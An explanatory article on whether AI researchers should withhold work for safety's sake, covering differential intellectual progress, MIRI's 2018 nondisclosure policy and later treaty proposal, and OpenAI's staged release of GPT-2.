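# Withholding AI research for safety's sake: publication norms and differential intellectual progress

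## What is the argument for withholding AI research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have worked in the open for most of the field's history. They present results at conferences, post drafts on public servers and often release their code. A minority think some of this work should stay private because it speeds up the development of powerful AI more than it speeds up progress on how to make such AI safe. Two organisations have acted on versions of that view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, stopped publishing by default in 2018, and OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Much of the reasoning about such decisions starts from a principle called differential intellectual progress.

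### The principle and its origin

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), put forward the principle of differential intellectual progress in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They defined it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, it means that safety research should outpace capabilities research, which expands what AI systems can do, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. Muehlhauser's *The AI Problem, with Solutions* (2012) describes the same idea as a race between the two kinds of research. He thought capabilities research was winning and increasing its lead, and that humanity might not get a second chance after the first superhuman system.

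The idea broadened differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that a ban probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach could be fatal to everyone. But people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore wanted policy to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could acquire the means of attack, since a secret that many already share is extremely hard to contain. He counted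 work that helped attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country did it.

Bostrom was writing about technologies. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that a good outcome from AI would also depend on solving problems in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, and in the theory of value. Solutions to such problems are hardly technologies, so they extended the principle to intellectual work in general and kept Bostrom's version as a special case. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, extended it further to philosophical reflection, social science and institutions for cooperation. A 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis proposed a still broader category, "differential progress", which includes changes that need no new ideas, such as the spread of democracy. The move from technologies to ideas matters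 most for the question of secrecy, because a research group mainly produces ideas and can keep them to itself by not writing them up.

### From the principle to secrecy

The definition makes no mention of secrecy. Four steps lead there, and each depends on a premise that someone could deny.

1. Safety work needs time. This assumes that the understanding needed to make powerful AI safe will not simply arrive along with the AI.
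2. Some results speed up capabilities more than they speed up safety. For this to guide anyone, researchers must be able to recognise such results before releasing them.
3. Publication spreads a result to everyone, including careless developers. The harm depends on those developers using the result, and on their not being about to find it anyway.
4. Researchers should therefore withhold such results. This assumes that silence really delays the spread, and that it costs less than it saves.

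Bostrom supported the first premise in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He pointed out that faster AI progress leaves less time for direct safety research and for the slower work of improving institutions, methods and international coordination. He added that safety researchers already tend to share their work, so more openness across the field would help them less than it would help everyone else.

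The second premise is harder to satisfy because work with quite another purpose can produce a capability-relevant insight, a finding that would help someone build more powerful AI. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a small AI safety company, sets secrecy rules on the expectation that staff will come across such insights while studying alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. An infohazard, or information hazard, is true information whose spread could cause harm. The rules cover code, techniques and theories for training neural networks faster. They also cover revealing to outsiders that Conjecture uses, or is merely interested in, a speed-up that someone else has already published, since the attention draws more people to the idea.

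In *So You Want to Save the World*, an early list of open problems, Muehlhauser wrote that most work on safe AI architectures would bring both safe and unsafe AI closer, and would make unsafe AI in particular easier to build. Yet it seemed that nobody could build safe AI without that work. Secrecy seems to offer a way out, because researchers can do the work and keep the results from people who would use only the parts that help build unsafe AI.

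Probably no one can reliably sort protective technologies from dangerous ones. The scientist Michael Nielsen collected cases in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) where well-informed people disagree about what counts as protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought the one Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely. Some people told Nielsen that devices linking brains to computers are obviously protective, and others told him they are obviously dangerous. The most awkward case is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which listed superintelligence itself among the technologies especially worth promoting, on the ground that it would help with other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class superintelligence that way.

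On the third step, publication has the disadvantage that it can't be undone. Conjecture tells its staff to assume that anything they have made public stays public permanently.

Withholding research also depends on people keeping secrets, which becomes less likely as more people know them. Conjecture calculates in its policy that if each of 30 people independently has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is about 74% (0.99^30). At 95% per person it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture therefore limits each secret project to a written list of names. It acknowledges that this hampers research, because people do better alignment research when they can put questions to many colleagues, and most ideas are useful mainly for prompting other people's thinking. Convergence Analysis tentatively preferred advancing protective work to restricting knowledge, partly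 because restrictions provoke more resistance and seem to have a mixed record.

### A basic rule

A little algebra makes the trade-off in these steps easier to see. Let the safety lead be the time between having the understanding needed to make a powerful AI system safe and having the means to build that system. If the understanding arrives at date S and the means at date C, the lead is C − S. It is negative if the means come first. Now suppose that publishing a result brings the understanding forward by *a* months and the dangerous capability forward by *b* months. The new lead is

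(C − *b*) − (S − *a*) = (C − S) + (*a* − *b*).

Publication lengthens the lead only when *a* exceeds *b*. The cases below are illustrations with invented numbers, counted in months from today.

| | Safety understanding arrives | Dangerous capability arrives | Safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result stays private | 118 | 120 | 2 months |
| Published, *a* = 3, *b* = 1 | 115 | 119 | 4 months |
| Published, *a* = 1, *b* = 4 | 117 | 116 | −1 month |

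In the last row, publication advances safety research by one month and capabilities research by four, which turns a narrow lead into a deficit. A sincere safety paper could therefore do harm on balance. The middle row is an equally strong argument against secrecy, because withholding that result would give up two months of lead. Nobody can determine *a* and *b* from a real paper, and the rule needs correcting when rivals are close to the same finding or when secrecy slows the group that practises it.

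### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

The rule treats publication as a single act, whereas Bostrom's 2017 paper distinguishes several kinds of openness. A project can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and can to some extent choose among them. Bostrom asked how openness affects two long-run problems. The control problem is how to get advanced AI to do what its designers intend. What he called the political problem is how to get whoever holds such AI to use it for the common good.

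In the near term he expected almost any extra openness to be beneficial, mainly because useful techniques would spread at little cost. He worried about sharing science and source code in the final stretch before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the lead. If the leading developer then needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling its system, it cannot pause that long without being overtaken by a less careful team. It has the same difficulty if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

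Bostrom gave this loss of slack far more weight than the speeding-up of AI, because he thought marginal changes in openness would alter the pace only modestly. The leading developer would lose the freedom to wait even if dangerous AI arrived at almost the same time, so *b* does not quite measure this harm. Bostrom did not judge data sharing separately, but the same reasoning implies that it would remove one more difference between competitors.

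Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it did not lead to too much openness of other kinds. One reason is that developers get plenty of objective feedback on what a system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety, and outside critics can help correct them. Safety is also a public good, so outsiders may put relatively more of their effort into it than a developer with a product to build would. Bostrom noted that this second reason reverses for an exceptionally altruistic group, because newcomers might dilute its focus.

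He also welcomed openness about goals, because it should help projects whose aims many people share, and because rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to neglect safety. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps governments and the public prepare but may also intensify the race.

His case against open science and code depends on timing. If dangerous AI is far off, today's results will have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so early openness does little harm. A project could start open and close later, although a policy it can reverse doesn't credibly commit it to sharing the benefits. The case also depends on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of people now alive die each year, so someone who gives them priority over future generations has a strong reason to want advanced AI sooner.

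### Three motives for secrecy

A lab that publishes nothing may be trying to slow the development of AI capabilities, prevent misuse or protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which from the lack of publications alone.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) clearly states the first motive. The company wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. It also said that it trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Conjecture's rules likewise cover information that speeds up the arrival of general AI, but not information that would merely embarrass Conjecture.

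The worry about misuse is that a particular person might do harm with a particular tool. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for withholding GPT-2. Bostrom thought that releasing code for autonomous weapons would be undesirable, and he knew of nobody who wanted to release it, but he observed that basic AI research rarely has a single application that a lab could withhold.

The commercial motive is the oldest of the three. A firm earns more from an idea while its competitors lack it. But Bostrom noted that talented researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a secretive employer has more trouble hiring them. Academics can also have a competitive reason for secrecy. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. Mathematicians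 may respond by no longer sharing promising directions, out of fear of being overtaken rather than concern for safety.

Only the first motive, slowing capabilities, follows directly from differential intellectual progress as applied to AI. The general principle can also cover misuse, as in Bostrom's biological examples, but the argument then depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, rather than on safety research's lead over capabilities. The motives also affect whom a lab would share results with. A lab worried about misuse could share a result with a trustworthy competitor, but a lab trying to slow capabilities might want to withhold it from that competitor most of all, because skilled developers are best able to build on it.

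The two motives can also lead to different decisions about safety techniques that have commercial value. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as safety research, and acknowledges that it also generates economic value. A firm protecting its revenue would keep such a method private, while one protecting the safety lead would have to ask whether *a* exceeds *b*, and might well publish.

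### When the principle favours publishing

Differential intellectual progress means speeding up safety work as well as slowing capabilities work, and safety work tends to go faster when more people can read and contribute to it. Muehlhauser argued for both secrecy and publication in his *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012). "Friendly AI" was the Singularity Institute's term for AI with safe goals. He wrote that much of the institute's technical agenda should stay secret for the same reasons as "the DNA for a synthesized supervirus", but that other parts were safe to explain. He wanted to publish those parts so that a broad research community could contribute. He budgeted two months of work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading researcher, 150 hours of his own time and $40,000 for other contributors.

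His safe list included the problem of deriving a utility function, a formal statement of what an agent should maximise, from realistic models of human choice. A reader replied that success in closely related work, defining a utility function over real-world quantities, would be a step towards catastrophe. The reader argued that the AI systems of the day were safe precisely because they lacked such a function.

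Because of disagreements like that, a group needs a default for results that nobody can classify. Conjecture keeps a new project secret at first if it could conceivably advance capabilities. It then publishes only if every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. MIRI had made nondisclosure its default four years earlier.

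## Why did MIRI stop publishing by default in 2018, and what came of it?

MIRI had spent years on mathematical questions about how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 it added a programme that involved writing software. The programme's most ambitious aim was to find a new foundation for optimisation, a computer's search for something that scores well on a chosen measure. Most modern AI is made by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, but the resulting systems are very hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly but produce systems people could understand and align, even if it was less efficient.

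Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described the purpose of this work as deconfusion, MIRI's word for research that makes it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. In one of his examples, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today needn't be, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares hoped that MIRI could do the same for alignment before anyone built powerful AI.

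### The policy and its reasons

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless there was an "explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result because it expected a specific safety benefit, so a harmless result with no obvious benefit would stay private too.

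Soares, under whose name the announcement appeared, gave five reasons:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.
- Half-finished ideas would not help many outsiders.
- Staff would reach important insights sooner if they spent their time on research instead of explaining it and defending their intuitions.
- Deconfusion might lead to capability-relevant insights, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about that.
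- Staff could share ideas with each other first, and check them for danger only before releasing them more widely.

Of MIRI's reasons, only the worry about capability-relevant insights and the change in when staff check for danger concern capabilities, and both are partly about speed. A group with nothing dangerous to hide could give the other reasons just as well.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in the announcement how anxiously MIRI had checked logical induction for danger before publishing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. It involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss such a result among themselves before anyone checked it for danger.

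Soares saw little value in early publication, and he explained why with an example from physics. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's work at the time was at best like Faraday's notes, and that most people could wait for the equations. But Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept his notes private. The argument is also in some tension with the worry about capabilities, since notes too confused to help a safety researcher should be hard for anyone else to exploit, at least at first.

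### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares thought that successful deconfusion might or might not end up advancing capabilities, and he used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate the difference.

Computers store many numbers only approximately, and ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't show how large the resulting errors have become. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. For the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives the bounds 1.97 and 2.03. This guarantees a limit on the error but doesn't make the calculation faster. A similar alignment insight would make AI safer without making it more powerful. Soares thought MIRI should spread such insights as widely as possible so that capabilities researchers would adopt them.

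Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms, even though probability theory can't by itself identify pictures of cats and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's concepts helped AI researchers in a similar way, publishing them might eventually advance capabilities more than safety.

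Soares doubted that anyone could tell the two kinds of insight apart in advance, because nobody knows which ideas will follow from a new concept five or ten years later. He concluded that MIRI should delay releases, perhaps for a very long time, while it worked out where each insight led. His concern was that *b*, the boost to capabilities in the basic rule, is unknown. But *a*, the boost to safety, is unknown for the same reason, so secrecy by default also gives up safety benefits that nobody can foresee. By the same reasoning, the founders of probability theory should have withheld their work.

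The case for waiting to publish weakens if powerful AI is close. If deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI, was already about to produce general AI in 2018, capabilities researchers would build it that way before they had time to turn a new concept into a working system. MIRI's work would then matter mainly if people could apply it directly to deep learning systems, which is a reason to share it. Many at MIRI found such short timelines plausible, but the staff disagreed among themselves, and Soares would not commit to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

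### Evidence from closed retreats

Soares also wrote that researchers who work in public tend to flinch away from an idea if they haven't thought through how it might advance capabilities, which takes effort. Because alignment and capabilities research are so closely related, he suspected that these researchers were avoiding most of the deep ideas they were looking for.

His evidence was what he and his colleagues had noticed in themselves. MIRI had set up closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out without a tedious approval process and the active support of everyone involved. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely there. Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) linked to the announcement, and a commenter there recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly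 about the attacks they are trying to prevent. The commenter thought that having to keep their thoughts separate from their conversation had a real downside.

This evidence is weak. MIRI did not report comparing closed retreats with open ones, or counting the useful ideas that came out of either. MIRI (2020) later observed that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and presumed that much of the effect came from their novelty and limited length. Closed retreats have those advantages too, so secrecy may explain only part of their benefit.

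### The costs MIRI accepted

MIRI admitted that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. With less work to show, it would struggle to attract researchers, and it would have fewer trial collaborations in which to judge them. It would get less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. Donors would have less information when deciding whether to support it. Keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction. Outside researchers working on the same problems would miss insights that might have sped up their work, but Soares wasn't very worried about this because he thought few of them were getting much from MIRI's papers.

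He also acknowledged that the later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely somebody is to waste effort rediscovering it. MIRI planned to make up for some of the recruiting problem with workshops and internships, but expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy earlier. By 2018 it had more money and saw outreach as less of its job, so it thought it could accept them.

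On balance, Soares expected "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research. This is a stronger claim than the usual argument for secrecy, which is that keeping capability-relevant insights private is worth slowing safety research. If he was right, MIRI's secrecy would help safety research progress relative to capabilities research even if none of MIRI's results were dangerous.

The early figures don't show how much the policy hurt MIRI's fundraising and hiring. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported raising just over $5.1 million, 12% less than the year before. But the policy was only weeks old when the year ended, and MIRI said a cryptocurrency boom had swollen donations in 2017. It had hired three researchers toward a target of ten by the end of 2019, and now expected to reach six to eight. Secrecy did not cut MIRI off from large donors, since Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave it $4.38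 million in 2020.

### What became of the hidden research

In December 2019 MIRI still described its progress as steady, although it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project or moved to different research.

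The project's failure doesn't show whether secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious research often fails in public too and no open version of the project exists for comparison. Secrecy isn't among the three causes Soares suggested, but it could have contributed to two of them, since outside critics sometimes catch a flawed theory or a badly designed experiment early. Nobody can say that secrecy prevented any harm either, because a project that never worked may have had little to leak. The slow progress was disappointing because the policy was supposed to speed up research, but an open project might have been even slower.

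MIRI still published some of its research. In 2020 it pointed to two public pieces of theory that it found especially interesting: Cartesian frames, a new way to model an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners that may not have considered the true state of the world. But it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

### Complaints from outside

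Some early readers worried about the policy's effect on newcomers. In the comments on Bensinger's post, one argued that many future breakthroughs would come from people who were not yet researchers, and that these people learn by reading MIRI's work and would happily read rough notes if proper papers took too long to write. A doctoral student feared spending a dissertation on insights that MIRI already had. Another reader thought the policy was very bad for building a research field but sensible for a group that wanted only to make research progress.

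Donors could not easily tell why an organisation published nothing. A reviewer who compared AI safety organisations in 2018 noted that a group might have produced nothing publishable, or its members might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets. A researcher with MIRI funding replied that it was fair to judge an organisation by its public output alone, but that having private work as well shouldn't disqualify it. She published most of her own work because she dropped any line of inquiry that she thought would increase risk, a deliberate version of the self-restraint that Soares wanted to remove.

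Even MIRI found it harder to track its progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led its mathematical research, had predicted how much progress the group would make on each of several problems in 2018, and afterwards graded the published results. More of the work had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI cautioned that the grades did not measure its overall progress. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose.

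After the main project failed, a critic complained that MIRI had discussed its general mistakes but had never published a detailed post-mortem of the research. Without one, others could not check what went wrong and might repeat it. This objection is harder to answer than the complaints about donors, because safety researchers can learn from a failed approach. MIRI would have had a reason to keep even its failures private if it still feared that its ideas could help capabilities research, but outsiders could not judge how serious that danger was.

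The same dispute came up again during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. A commenter asked for a list of recent outputs and budgets, with at least the type of project and hours of work for anything too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI kept its research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but that it didn't provide exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without fully justifying each one. The employee said donors who wanted a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less of their money. Asked about failures, the employee named a "2020/2021" research push, calling it the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. This may not be the project that Soares gave up on in December 2020, since that one began in 2017.

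### From withholding research to banning it

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found the public more receptive to warnings about AI than they had expected. Withholding its own results could do little to stop the field from advancing, and MIRI began to argue that governments should stop others from doing the most dangerous research.

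In November 2025, the group's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little less than some well-known models of 2025 had used, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would also track specialised AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

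Limits on computing power alone would not work for long, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it while staying below both thresholds. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the agreement last.

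Article VIII therefore restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. A new international body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning researchers could do it under monitoring. Countries could not conduct prohibited research or help others with it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

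Under Article IX, each country would set penalties and provide a secure way to report prohibited discoveries made by accident. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and be based inside high-risk organisations. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that countries could respond to attempts to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action.

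The closest precedent to MIRI's policy is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled it, but the government dropped the case.

The draft would require officials to decide which ideas advance general capabilities, possibly years before the effects appear. The same problem led MIRI to default to secrecy in 2018. MIRI's search for a broadly applicable alternative to gradient descent might well have counted as restricted research, since Article VIII covers other approaches to AI as well as deep learning.

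Governments would also need to know whether others were obeying. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examined 28 ways to check, without taking a view on exactly which research to ban. Interviews, ordinary intelligence work, protected channels for whistleblowers and signed statements from several employees would be straightforward to introduce. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, so governments could watch many of them. Scher's informal guess is that criminalising the research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level.

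Methods for checking what chips are doing need much more development. Automated tools could review code or look for forbidden experiments, but inspectors would have to know that the tools had seen everything and that nobody had fooled the tools. Reviewing research plans in advance has the long-standing problem that their consequences are hard to predict. Governments could also try to keep existing algorithms from spreading, but these are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure.

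Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. That is below the draft agreement's threshold of 16, and too small for any known method to detect reliably. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so a secret project would probably need more chips eventually, which would make it easier to find. But AI systems are taking over more of the research. Once they can do most of it, a hidden project will still need chips but few human experts, so inspectors will have fewer people to interview and there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban.

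## What did OpenAI hold back with GPT-2, and what did that achieve?

With GPT-2, OpenAI published the idea and held back the finished product, nearly the reverse of MIRI, which kept its ideas private. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model that could continue almost any opening with a page or more of coherent text. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

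OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would not release the full model's weights, the dataset or the training code. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. OpenAI did publish a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model.

OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It knew that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2 from the paper, and hoped only to limit how many groups had such a model at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. People later described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", which is stronger than anything in the announcement. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wasn't sure it was right,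 and wanted AI researchers to start debating publication norms, as biologists and computer security researchers already did.

OpenAI had anticipated such a decision in its 2018 Charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Publishing less about capabilities while still sharing safety research is close to differential intellectual progress, but OpenAI did not plan to slow its capabilities work. The Charter commits it to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

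### Nine months of staged release

The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing the larger models. In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, which means publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time between stages to study the effects.

| 2019 | Parameters in the released model | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
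| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report |

Four research groups got early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the terms. Partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research, could not pass it on, and had to update OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting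 it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

These agreements took a lot of negotiating, and every additional partner made a leak more likely. They also gave OpenAI some control over the people assessing its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

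### What the delay revealed

The Cornell work, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether people would believe GPT-2's writing. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a disinformation team might, so the 72% is a result for GPT-2 with human help.

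A follow-up study replaced the human editor with a script that discarded outputs with common faults, such as stray advertisements. Readers rated the text for clarity, accuracy and believability, which the researchers combined into a credibility score. In November OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. The 774-million model, which OpenAI had released in August, thus scored 0.65 higher than the 355-million model, while the full model scored only 0.19 higher than the 774-million one. OpenAI cited that smaller difference as a reason to release the full model. Some readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

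Detection was less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy in tests where half the samples were human writing. But people wrote most of the text online in 2019, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong in practice. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts come from a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its flags would be false. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Releasing the detector also helped anyone who wanted to practise evading it.

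The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be misused by training it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, after which it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. OpenAI monitored public forums for real misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing, but no evidence that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues thought most of this discussion came from media coverage of the February announcement, and it had died down by mid-May. The publicity about withholding GPT-2 may have attracted some of the interest OpenAI was worried about.

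The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the delay was useful. OpenAI could not observe skilled criminals or governments, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. For most of the period the public had only the smaller models, so OpenAI's monitoring could not show what people would have done with the full one. The lack of misuse on forums is consistent both with the delay having prevented harm and with there having been no harm to prevent.

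Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since taken the second view, calling the concern about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He added that the worry led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adjust to each. Altman offered no data, and his company earns money by releasing models, but he was admitting that OpenAI had been wrong.

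### How long the secret lasted

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs that month, partly to prove it could be done.

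So OpenAI's restraint kept a comparable model from the public for about six months, and the last three months of the schedule added very little protection. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August. It said it had continued with the plan anyway to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

OpenAI had trouble finding out how far the replications had got, because labs usually keep results private until they publish and it wasn't clear whom to ask. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication channels between organisations, since the effect of withholding a model depends heavily on what everyone else does.

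### The dispute over whether it was worth it

One of critics' two main complaints was that outsiders could not properly check OpenAI's results without the weights, the data or the training code. A wealthy lab could train its own copy, but a university group often couldn't, so the restrictions mostly hurt researchers with little computing power. Solaiman and colleagues recognised this problem with private sharing. The other complaint was that OpenAI had raised an alarm over a model that did not deserve one. Some researchers dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

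Some of OpenAI's critics accepted that the technology was dangerous and thought this was a reason to share it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to guard against misuse. Rowan Zellers helped build Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. He argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Even so, his team at first gave the weights of Grover's larger versions only to researchers who asked.

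Defenders of the staged release mostly valued it as a precedent. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought it did little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be a useful example for later projects. There were some early signs that others were following the example. Hugging Face withheld some of its models, and AI21 Labs released only a version comparable in size to models already public.

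The precedent had less influence after that. According to The Decoder, companies preferred to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some experts still recommended staged release, but also described how easily the method can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

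### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Many of the arguments about GPT-2 came from computer security, where researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw and publish it after a short delay. Gokaslan pointed out that this delay is often about a month, much shorter than OpenAI's. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison with computer security is valid.

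In their framework, publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. The same two conditions apply to defenders, but people must also work on a solution, a solution must exist, and it must be possible to put it in place at reasonable cost. Software tends to meet these additional conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

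AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The trick relied on people recognising each other by voice, and society would lose a lot by giving that up. Telling the public to distrust what it reads can also do harm, because people may stop believing true information too. Large platforms such as Facebook also employ many AI researchers, so defenders may be the most able to make a discovery themselves if nobody publishes it.

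Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the loss of security. The GPT-2 detection results support their doubts about defence, since the best detector was not good enough to use alone. OpenAI's monitoring gives less support to their concern about attackers, at least the unskilled ones it could observe.

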